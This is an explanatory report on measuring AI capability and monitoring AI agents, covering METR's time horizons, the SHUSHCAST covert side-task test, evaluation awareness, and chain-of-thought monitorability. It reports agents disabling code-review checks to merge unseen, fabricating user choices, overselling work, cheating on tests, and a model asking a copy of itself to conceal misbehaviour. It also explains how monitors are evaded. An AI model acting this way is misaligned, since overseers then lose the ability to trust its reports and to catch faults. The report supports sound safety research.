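METR thinks the prompted examples are often obvious and that its results may overestimate how well monitors would do against a model that had learned to hide its intentions. The results could also underestimate how well monitors would catch cruder behaviour, because METR told its prompted agents to avoid detection, whereas many natural cheats from the same period did nothing to disguise their code.

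Monitors that couldn't see the reasoning trace detected reward hacking about as well as those that could, but were noticeably worse at detecting sandbagging. Cheating usually leaves evidence in the code, while an agent that fails on purpose may leave evidence only in its trace. METR concludes that nobody should rely on transcript monitoring to catch sandbagging, and that detection may require comparing a model's results across many tasks.

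### Deciding whether to believe a score

For its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, METR used an AI monitor to review the model's reasoning and also asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist". METR said the answers made it more confident that its capability measurements and monitoring results were not misleading. The monitor was useful, but it missed a few obvious cases of reward hacking that METR found by other means.

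The checklist covered facts that test transcripts could not establish. Three months later, METR published a summary of the assurances it had received for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI said that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, and that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It also said that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results, and that it had told METR about any technique it knew would drastically improve the model's performance.

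The statement about training matters most, because the absence of warnings from the monitor would provide little reassurance if OpenAI had trained the model to keep bad intentions out of its trace. METR did not verify OpenAI's answers and assumed for its assessment that they were true.

METR also checked for sandbagging by comparing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's scores with the trend from earlier models and with the model's results on other benchmarks. The scores were roughly where METR expected, and the other results were similar. To deceive METR, the model would have had to underperform by a consistent amount across different tests without writing about it. METR thought this unlikely but called its evidence weak. The check would also miss a model far ahead of the trend that held its scores down to match it.

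Cheating made only a modest difference to that evaluation. METR estimated the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it can complete half the time. To do this, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes with cheating counted as failure and 3 hours 50 minutes with cheating counted as success. METR would have reached the same conclusion about risk with either figure.

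By June 2026 this was no longer true. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR obtained these estimates from the same runs:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR can measure reliably |

Each treatment relies on an assumption about what the model would have done without cheating. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, though models sometimes cheat on tasks they could solve. Counting it as a success assumes that the model could have. Discarding the runs left METR without data on several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. The upper end of the resulting interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

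The estimate also depends on how well the monitor detects cheating. Any cheat that METR missed stayed in the data as a success, and one such success on a very long task could shift the curve considerably. METR also noted that the wording of the instructions may affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating may be partly due to the test.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research, based on OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend, not on its own measurement. OpenAI had told METR about internal incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR said that a traditional pre-release evaluation could not establish whether later models were simply getting better at evading monitors.

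### The 2026 evaluations of Claude

METR's summaries for Anthropic's models show a similar shift towards evidence from the developer. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find a level of difficulty clearly beyond the model, but couldn't find one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved before, although it occasionally misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR relied partly on additional information from Anthropic in judging that the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

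METR (2026) used information from Anthropic as its primary evidence when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. This included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee who tracks how AI affects the company's research. METR ran only a few tests of its own. An outside evaluator who receives a benchmark score without the transcripts can't check whether the model cheated, so how far the score can be trusted depends partly on how well the developer monitors for cheating.

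Three weeks later, METR (2026) published its summary for Claude Opus 5.5, which it had tested on five tasks over ten business days. One task was a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR did not assess the model's alignment, meaning whether its aims and behaviour match what people intend. Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft, and METR approved the final text.

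Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 concluded that the model was still far from able to replace the company's research staff and that findings from external testing were consistent with this. But METR had said that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR's involvement is also not evidence that Opus 5.5 doesn't sandbag or cheat.

The most recent summary covers Claude Mythos 5.2, which METR (2026) considered a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to verify. METR based this mainly on the speedrun and on information from Anthropic. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's wider review of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which described these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

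### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, and it can directly spoil a measurement of capability. BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. A correct answer obtained this way is not evidence that the model can search the web well.

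METR wrote in its *Progress Report December* (2026) that AI systems are typically aware when someone is testing them, and that they can and do behave better as a result. A monitor might therefore correctly report that a model behaved honestly in a test, even though the same model would behave differently in ordinary use.

A reviewer can count how often a model mentions in its trace that it may be in a test, but a low count is hard to interpret. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5. The newer model might have been worse at recognising tests, or it might have recognised them without mentioning it.

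There is evidence for the second possibility from an earlier model, Opus 4.6. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes Anthropic's finding that the model mentioned tests less than Opus 4.5 did, although further analysis suggested that it could often tell tests from real use without saying so. Mowshowitz argues that such remarks should become more common as models learn to recognise tests, then rarer as they learn to keep quiet about it. A test result may be of little use even when the model does mention the test. Ivanov quotes Anthropic's account of preliminary work on Opus 4.6 by Apollo, which found no extreme misalignment but saw so much awareness of testing that it could draw few conclusions about alignment.

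It is also difficult to show that awareness of being tested causes better behaviour. Apollo Research originally reported a correlation between GPT-5's remarks about being tested and its honesty. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* withdraws the claim that this was clear evidence of the model behaving honestly because it recognised the test. Such a correlation can have other causes. For instance, if the most artificial scenarios also give a model the least reason to deceive, it will be both more suspicious and more honest in them.

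An experiment can separate these explanations by changing what the model believes and keeping everything else the same. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) tried this on a honeypot, a scenario built to tempt a model into misbehaving. peralice added one sentence to the start of the instructions, saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

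Without the extra sentence, Fable 5.2 cheated almost five times as often, so a tester who saw only the 7% would underestimate its cheating. The sentence tells the model that it is in a test, but it also implies that somebody cares how the agent behaves, which a model could take as a hint to follow the rules. peralice spent only a couple of days on the work, reported this comparison for a single scenario and called the results very tentative.

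Other observations in the same post make the low cheating rate look less reassuring. On a larger set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. peralice first suspected that the remaining cases were grader errors. A closer look showed that Fable 5.2 had lied about its solutions, claiming to have used numbers that differed from those in its code. It also exploited weaknesses in an ordinary programming benchmark task that was not designed as a trap.

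Anthropic looks for evaluation awareness inside the model as well as in its written output. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator uses tools that read a model's internal activity during a test, and a judge rates the evidence from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. In Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts received such a rating, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

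cheema objects that Anthropic did not estimate how the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. A model that recognises every test and behaves the same anyway would have what cheema calls evaluation invariance, and testers could still trust its results. The 43% alone can't show how close Mythos 5.2 comes to that. Experiments like peralice's, repeated over many scenarios and with different wordings, would provide more direct evidence.

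METR is considering several responses, including highly realistic simulations, though it is unsure whether these are feasible. It is also exploring ways to detect when a model is thinking about being tested, either from its trace or with probes, simple detectors that read the model's internal activity. METR could also help companies track and investigate misbehaviour in real use.

### Misbehaviour in ordinary coding work

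In August 2026, researchers measured misbehaviour in about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, taken from a public dataset called SWE-chat and from their own work. These sessions were not set up as tests, so the agents had no test to recognise. There was also no official score to manipulate, so the researchers looked for related behaviour. They defined overselling as giving the user a more favourable picture of the work than the evidence supports, and monitor evasion as weakening a check on the agent's work without permission, for example by skipping a required review or disabling a failing test.

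The researchers defined overselling in a way that avoided part of the intent problem. An AI judge decided whether a reasonable user, reading only the agent's messages, would get a false impression that the agent could easily have corrected, whether or not the agent meant to deceive. To count as severe, a case had to have serious consequences or be flagrant. When assessing severity, the judge did consider what the agent could have known, which separated an agent that mistakenly misread a test result from one that invented a result with no source.

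In one session, a tool for asking the user questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. Each time, the agent wrote down a specific choice for the user, and it saved these choices in a file that other agents would treat as settled. The user later asked where the answers had come from. A reviewer can call this fabrication without knowing what the agent believed, because the empty answers gave the agent no reason to think the user had chosen anything in particular.

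An example of monitor evasion was similarly clear. An agent needed a reviewer's approval to merge its code into the project's main version. The agent switched off the approval requirement and a second check, merged its code, and switched both back on. It had told the user only that it was merging the code.

Other cases remained difficult. One agent reported that it had verified a new link in a website's menu, although it could not log in to see the page. It had written the link itself and the site had updated successfully, so the claim was probably true. The researchers treated this as a borderline case of overselling.

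The researchers had Claude Fable draft the judge's rules from descriptions and examples, then revised the draft by hand and tried it on 100 random sessions. Claude Opus 5 then did the judging. For every case judged severe, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the best argument it could that the misbehaviour was absent, then decided whether to overturn the verdict. The judge found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%.

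Unlike the counts in MALT, these are estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in a body of ordinary work. They could still be too low, because the researchers concentrated on avoiding false alarms and told the judge not to call a case severe when the evidence was unclear. Omissions were also especially hard to find, because the judge had to check a whole session to confirm that an agent had never run a required review.

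The rate also depends on whose sessions are in the data. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion, possibly because that user had set unusually detailed rules for reviewing code. An agent can evade a check only if the user requires one, so a careful user's records can contain more violations than a careless user's. The researchers warned against comparing models on these figures because each model had worked on a different mix of tasks.

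Users' reactions did not always show whether an action should be labelled misbehaviour either. In one session, an agent repeatedly overrode the protections on a project's main code, and the user responded by asking for more changes. The user may have been happy to skip the usual process, or may not have noticed what the agent had done.

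## Monitoring an agent more capable than its monitor

A company that monitors its agents with another AI model has to run that model on everything the agents do. A weaker model costs less to run but is more likely to miss something. METR wants to find out how much weaker a monitor can safely be than the agent it watches.

Developers currently often use monitors that are not much weaker than their agents. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes using one leading AI agent to monitor another as typical. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) says that developers often build monitors from their own internal models.

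Besides being cheaper, an older, weaker model might be a safer monitor than a copy of the agent, provided it could still follow what the agent was doing. monika_j and Hobbhahn, who propose claims that outside evaluators could test inside an AI company, treat a monitor's ability to detect a rogue agent separately from whether people can trust the monitor. A copy of the agent would understand the agent's work well, but it might also share the agent's faults. GPT-5.6 Sol has already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

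The problem is clearest when a company monitors its most capable agent. The company has no stronger model to use as the monitor, so the monitor can at best be as capable as the agent.

### How to measure a time horizon

METR compares agents with monitors on a single scale, the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced this measure with a set of 170 tasks. One task, which takes a person three seconds, is to pick out a particular type of file from four file names. Another, which takes a person eight hours, is to make a program for testing financial trades run thirty times faster.

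The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, collecting more than 800 attempts that took 2,529 hours in total. They estimated the times for 21 tasks themselves. When several people succeeded at a task, the researchers took the geometric mean of their times, which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average. Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted this curve to its successes and failures:

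P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability of success is 50%.

Kwa and colleagues found that the length of task models could complete 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the length they could complete 50% of the time. If a model's 50% horizon is two hours and the factor is five, the fitted curve predicts an 80% chance of success on a 24-minute task and a 20% chance on a ten-hour task.

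A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human expert, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

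### The ratio between two horizons

The ratio R is the agent's time horizon divided by the monitor's, and it describes how far ahead the agent is. Kwa and colleagues measured a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. R would be about 1.25 if o3 monitored GPT-5, and 0.8 if GPT-5 monitored o3.

The curve above suggests why a ratio might be more useful than a difference in hours. If the curves for two models are equally steep, the agent's odds of completing a task are R^β times the monitor's, however long the task is. For the β in the two-hour example, an R of 5 multiplies the odds by 4, so the agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that the monitor could complete half the time.

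Some measurement errors also cancel out in the ratio. All the models attempt the same tasks, so an unusually easy set raises every horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the errors for different models were highly correlated. If the human times were all twice as long as they should be, both horizons would double and R would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3. That would be serious for a single horizon, but it wouldn't affect R if it applied equally to every task.

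Real errors are probably less uniform. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on problems from METR's own software, contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. An error that varies this much from task to task will cancel only partly, especially if it is larger for long tasks, which mainly affect the stronger model's horizon.

R also grows if a company improves its agents and keeps the same monitor. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizons of leading models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. In a year, R would grow by a factor of about 3.3 at the slower rate and 8 at the faster one. A company that trusts only last year's model as a monitor would face a gap of about this size.

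### The SHUSHCAST prototype

In January 2026, METR published early results from SHUSHCAST, the prototype test in which agents carry out a secret side task alongside a main one. METR told the agents not to alert the monitor, which could see the transcript and the main task's instructions but not the side task's instructions.

The six main tasks came from HCAST. In one, the agent had to look up the number of votes cast in an Austrian election, which takes a person about two minutes. In another, it had to identify a molecule from its formula and a description of its spectrum, which takes a person about 16 minutes. Three were levels of a single game in which the agent had to get a secret out of a small language model. The last was an exercise from a machine-learning course. METR's table lists an estimate of eight hours for it, although the accompanying text gives four hours as the maximum for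 any main task.

The nine side tasks were mostly much shorter. The easiest was to count the odd numbers in a list of seven, and the hardest was a puzzle that would take a person an estimated two hours. Others involved copying a line of text into a file or installing software, which was harmless in some versions and had a severe security flaw in another.

METR fixed the false positive rate at 5%. Its main outcome was "percent uncaught", the share of runs in which the agent completed the side task and the monitor did not flag the run.

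Percent uncaught combines an agent's ability to complete the side task with its ability to avoid detection. An agent scores 50 if it completes half of its side tasks and is never caught, or if it completes them all and is caught half the time, but the monitor has failed completely only in the first case. Even GPT-5 failed the side task in 9% of runs, and OpenAI's o3-pro often refused certain side tasks. METR therefore also calculated how often the monitor missed an agent that had completed its side task.

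### What the prototype found

Models with longer time horizons were better at both monitoring and evading monitors. METR tested whether the ratio R could summarise the two effects. When monitors couldn't see the agents' reasoning, percent uncaught tended to rise with R, and METR concluded that R seemed to predict an agent's chance of success.

Part of this relationship may have little to do with how well monitors evaluate transcripts. A more capable agent completes more side tasks, which raises percent uncaught even if the agent is no better at avoiding notice. Some older monitors also couldn't process long transcripts, and METR counted these as if the monitor had rated them entirely innocent. This affected 23% of runs for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 8.7% for DeepSeek-R1, but less than 4% for every other monitor. Splitting long transcripts into pieces, as METR did for MALT, might therefore improve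 the weakest monitors' scores.

METR also looked for a relationship between task length and how easy the agents were to monitor. It found nothing convincing, and thinks its set of tasks was probably too small and too uniform.

Access to the agent's reasoning made a large difference for GPT-5 and a small one for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table gives the share of successful side tasks that monitors caught, averaged across monitors.

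| Agent | Reasoning hidden | Reasoning visible | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, full reasoning traces | 52% | 80% | 28 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, summarised traces | 72% | 78% | 6 points |

METR corrected these figures on 23 July 2026. It had first reported catch rates for GPT-5 of 30% when monitors had no access to its reasoning and 88% when they did. The corrected rate is far higher without access and somewhat lower with it. The summary near the top of METR's page still gives an increase of over 50 percentage points from access, which the correction contradicts.

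METR suggests that the agents may differ because the summaries of Claude's reasoning left out useful evidence, or because monitors already caught Claude so often that there was less room for improvement. The second explanation doesn't seem sufficient, since access to the reasoning eliminated 58% of the misses for GPT-5 (28 of 48 points) but only 21% for Claude (6 of 28). However, the two agents' results come from different selections of runs, and METR warns against comparing them directly.

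The averages include weak monitors, and at OpenAI's request METR used only OpenAI's models to monitor GPT-5 when its reasoning was visible, so none of these percentages is an estimate of what the best monitor can do.

### From a correlation to a scaling law

A correlation between R and percent uncaught doesn't tell a company which monitor to buy. For that, it would need a formula such as this one, in which u is the share of successful side tasks that go uncaught:

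log(u/(1 − u)) = a + b × log R

The constant a describes how often an agent evades a monitor with the same time horizon, and b describes how quickly evasion increases as the agent's time horizon grows relative to the monitor's. Some invented numbers show how a company could use such a law. If one successful side task in five goes uncaught when R is 1, and the odds of evasion double whenever R doubles, then half would go uncaught at an R of 4 and two thirds at an R of 8. To reduce the share to 5%, the company would need a monitor with a time horizon almost five times the agent's.

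The company would have no monitor stronger than its strongest agent. It would have to give an equally strong or weaker monitor some other advantage, such as access to the agent's reasoning or to the intended solution. Each advantage might change a or b, so the company would need to measure both again for each arrangement.

The formula also implies, wrongly for some side tasks, that a strong enough monitor could catch almost everything. Several of SHUSHCAST's side tasks required little more than writing a short answer. They partly tested silent computation, which is reasoning that a model does without writing it down. A stronger monitor doesn't help if a run contains almost no evidence of the side task. METR plans to test silent computation separately from the ability to take forbidden actions unnoticed. On tasks that test for forbidden actions, a perfect monitor should in principle always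 be able to tell whether the agent succeeded.

### Whether the results apply to stronger systems

METR describes SHUSHCAST as early-stage work. Its six main tasks and nine side tasks offer limited variety, because three of the main tasks are versions of one game. A monitor that is good at recognising odd behaviour in that game has an advantage in those three tasks, but nobody knows how well it would do on a month-long research project. The thresholds were also noisy.

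The agents also had no training for the test. Ordinary training gives a model little practice at doing two jobs while hiding one of them, and METR made no special effort to help the agents do this well. METR thinks that agents could improve substantially and that this might change the trends. The monitors could improve too, since METR had not refined their instructions. In separate experiments, METR found that how it prompted a model greatly affected how accurately monitors could detect what the model was doing. The same two models, with the same R, could therefore produce quite different results.

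GPT-5 was the most capable agent in the test, and some of the other models dated from 2023 and 2024. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that in UK AISI's pre-release tests of newer models, many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents were weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. If that is right, a new agent might evade a monitor more often than an older agent did at the same R.

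A given value of R may also mean something different for stronger models. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They fitted a flexible curve instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI systems, while difficulty rose fairly steadily outside that range. A model can therefore progress much more easily from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

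This could affect predictions based on SHUSHCAST. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a co-author of the original paper, estimated that models of about GPT-4's generation could do tasks of around 15 minutes. A large R may correspond to only a small difference in ability between two models in that range, but probably corresponds to a larger one between two current models. A law fitted mainly to the older models could then underestimate how often a current agent would evade a weaker monitor.

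### When the time horizon stops working

The time horizons of the newest models are uncertain. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. If the model completes nearly every task, the data fit a wide range of horizons. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, introduced in January 2026.

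METR (2026) had already tried to solve the problem by including longer tasks in that set, but it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more. By the end of February, METR considered the new set nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of it. For example, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR employee, reports that of 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

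METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much this uncertainty affects R. With GPT-5 as the monitor, R would be about 5 if cheating counted as failure and more than 118 if it counted as success. Even a perfectly accurate scaling law would be of little use to a company that didn't know which value to use.

In November, Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America, which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and some more open-ended ones. Models did worse on the tasks that required judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations models designed for them useful. However, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as borderline above its bar for designing evaluations, up from clearly below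 it a year earlier.

These results raise the possibility that time horizon measures the wrong ability for a monitor. Much of a monitor's work is deciding whether an unusual action has an innocent explanation, which is closer to scoring an argument than to repairing a program. If models improve faster at programming than at judgement, a longer horizon could help an agent more than a monitor, and monitoring would then get worse even if R stayed at 1. But evading a monitor also takes judgement, and METR's earlier finding that agents were poor at stealth suggests that this ability lags too.

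METR also designed time horizons to give little weight to expertise. Filan pointed out to Rein that someone who knows how to solve a simple differential equation may do it as quickly as someone multiplies two two-digit numbers, although far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein replied that METR wanted to factor out the expertise a task requires and measure something closer to the number of actions involved. But expertise could determine whether a monitor catches dangerous behaviour. A model may be able to work on a long software project but know too little about cryptography to notice that an agent has weakened a cipher in a single step.

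### Training a monitor for its job

If monitoring depends partly on skills that a time horizon doesn't measure, developers may be able to train those skills directly. A small model trained only to recognise misbehaviour could be much cheaper than a general model that recognises it equally well, and R would no longer be a good guide to its catch rate.

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, to read a request together with an AI system's response or record of actions and decide whether the system had misbehaved. They used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of additional ones, so the training also takes little compute.

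Small models are still weaker monitors. In the same study, general-purpose models with openly available parameters did substantially worse as monitors than commercial ones, particularly at detecting misbehaviour consistently without raising too many false alarms. The researchers wanted to know whether training a monitor on known kinds of misbehaviour that are easy to provoke would help it recognise subtler kinds it had never seen. They trained some versions of the model on all their examples and others on a single category, so that they could test each version on categories missing from its training.

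This transfer matters for an agent more capable than its monitor. A monitor that recognises only the kinds of misbehaviour in its training data may filter common faults well, but a more capable agent is more likely to do something that isn't in the data. The test set helps to reveal shallow learning because it pairs each request with both a benign and a misbehaving response, so a monitor can't succeed by learning which requests tend to lead to trouble. The larger training set isn't strictly paired in this way, so a monitor could learn that shortcut from it.

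A monitor that succeeds on this benchmark might still fail on the longer runs of current agents. The researchers left out training examples longer than 32,768 tokens, or roughly 25,000 English words, and a long agent run can easily exceed that. A small monitor could read such a run in pieces, but might then miss a plan whose steps look harmless separately.

There is better evidence that evasion can be trained separately from general capability. METR's researchers trained a small model to fool a monitor with perhaps 25 times as many parameters. A law based on general capability would have predicted that the monitor would win easily. But the small model had the advantage of training against that particular monitor, so it only needed to find that monitor's weaknesses. A trained monitor has a harder job, because it has to recognise misbehaviour by agents that did not exist when its training ended.

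Training could teach a small monitoring model which actions a company considers serious, or how confident to be before raising an alarm. It would be less likely to give a model with 4 billion parameters the knowledge to tell a brilliant change to an unfamiliar program from a harmful one.

### Work that a program can check

In mathematics, a very weak checker can reliably check the work of a very capable system. A mathematician or an AI model can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program confirms that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier steps under fixed rules. The program can do this without being able to find the proof or explain why it works. It can check a million-line proof, which no person could read carefully, and it will reject an invalid step whether it is a mistake or an attempt to deceive.

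Some of the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons are also hard to do but easy to check. Rein described one that uses a modified version of MD5, a function that turns any file into a short string of characters. The agent must find two different inputs that produce the same string. Finding them takes a lot of expertise, but a program can check the answer by running the function on both inputs. Rein said that METR concentrates on software partly because it is much easier to check automatically than, say, creative writing.

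R hardly matters for a check of this kind, because the checker could be a few thousand lines of ordinary code with no time horizon. People still have to make sure that the checker works. They also have to make sure that the formal statement of the theorem means what they think it means, because the checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. But the statement is usually far shorter than the proof, so people can focus on a small part of the work.

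A monitor has to decide whether an agent did anything that nobody intended, and nobody can list all of those things in advance. In SHUSHCAST, METR could look for the side task it had assigned, but the monitor had to recognise that task without knowing what it was. By contrast, the tests that o4-mini passed by disabling an assertion were precise enough for a program to run, but they didn't cover everything the developers wanted.

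Companies can still use formal checks to give monitors less to do. For example, they could require an agent to supply a machine-checked proof that its program sorts any list correctly. The monitor could then rely on the sorting even if the program were too complicated for it to understand. It would still have to check whether the program did anything else, such as copying the list to another computer, unless the proof ruled that out too, and examine what the agent had done with its tools while writing the program.

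Automatic checks may also make agents improve faster than monitors. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven progress in programming and mathematics because programs can check the answers. It is harder to use when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Training a monitor this way requires runs for which somebody already knows the right verdict, and people can label only the runs they understand.

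## Reading an agent's written reasoning

A company with no stronger model to use as a monitor can still let the monitor read the agent's reasoning trace. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) reports that this helped considerably in its SHUSHCAST test, at least when the agent was GPT-5. But a model writes its trace to work out an answer rather than to inform a reader, so the trace may omit information the monitor needs.

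### Legible, faithful and monitorable

A reasoning trace is legible if a reader can follow it, and faithful if it describes what led the model to its answer. It is monitorable if a particular monitor can use it to find out a particular thing, such as whether the agent cheated.

A trace can have some of these properties and lack others. Suppose a chemistry question includes the remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. A model picks A because of the remark, but its trace gives a clear chemical argument instead. The trace is legible but unfaithful, and it would mislead a monitor looking for the remark's influence. Now suppose an agent writes that it will edit the scoring program to save time, when it is really doing so to raise its score. The stated reason is false, but the monitor still learns that the agent plans to tamper with the scoring.

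In the OpenAI study *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues argue that for most practical purposes a trace doesn't have to be faithful. They define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of the agent's actions, so it depends on the monitor as well as the agent. For example, an agent that reasons faithfully in French is unmonitorable for a monitor that can't read French.

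*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes an easier substitute for a full test. An AI model grades a trace on legibility and on coverage, meaning how much of the reasoning behind the answer the trace contains. These grades can show that a model has started to skip steps or write gibberish. They would probably not show the professor's influence, because the argument from chemistry looks complete.

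Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* describes a more worrying omission. Researchers trained models in environments where exploiting a flaw earned a high score. The models learned to do this, but in most of the environments they almost never mentioned it in their traces. A reader of the post replied that this was weak evidence against monitoring, because the hidden reasoning was so simple that the models didn't need to write it down.

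### The argument from necessity

That reply relies on a distinction that Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, draw between two reasons why traces can be useful. A model may have a propensity to think out loud, so that it writes its reasoning down even when it doesn't have to. Or it may be unable to do the task without writing. Further training could remove a propensity, whereas necessity would constrain even a model that wanted to hide its plans. The argument from necessity goes like this:

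1. The most serious misbehaviour is hard, and planning it takes a long series of reasoning steps, each depending on the one before.
2. A model can complete a long series of steps only by writing some of them down.
3. A monitor can understand what the model writes.
4. Therefore a monitor that reads the trace can see plans for the most serious misbehaviour.

The claim that models have to write comes from the design of the transformer, the type of neural network used in nearly all leading models. A transformer produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose a token, it passes information up through a stack of layers, and each layer can build on the results of those below. In an ordinary transformer, information can return from an upper layer to a lower one only through the chosen token, which the model reads before choosing the next.

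If a model has 100 layers and each performs one step, it can complete a chain of at most 100 dependent steps without writing. By writing 1,000 tokens, it can extend the chain to up to 100,000 steps, but the chain then has to pass through the text at least once every 100 steps. Layers don't correspond neatly to steps of human reasoning, so these figures only illustrate why there is a limit.

There is less reason to believe that monitors can understand the writing. Models first learn from human text, and Korbak and colleagues think this is why models tend to use words in their traces much as people do. The architecture doesn't require this, and a model could in principle use the same words to mean something else.

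Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a trace might contain only harmless-looking reasoning while the model works out the incriminating part internally. Mowshowitz, in *Astra is hard to monitor*, gives the example of a revolutionary whose notebook is read by the secret police, but who can still use it for train times as long as he doesn't write down why he is travelling. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the steps a model has to write down would give it away.

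In August 2025, METR gave models questions that they could not feasibly answer without a "clue", and tested whether a monitor could tell when they had used it. It found that if a model needed written reasoning to use the clue, its reasoning trace almost always contained enough information for the monitor to detect this. A trace could be unfaithful in other ways and still show whether the model had used the clue.

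In another experiment, a model solved a PhD-level problem in biology, chemistry or physics while trying to convince a monitor that it was working on a different one of these sciences. METR found that monitors with access to the trace were highly effective when the model had to reason to solve the problem, largely because the model nearly always stated its plan for evading the monitor prominently. This is encouraging for the models of 2025. But although the model had to write to solve the problem, it probably didn't have to state that it was going to deceive the monitor, so a more discreet model might do the same task with a less revealing trace.

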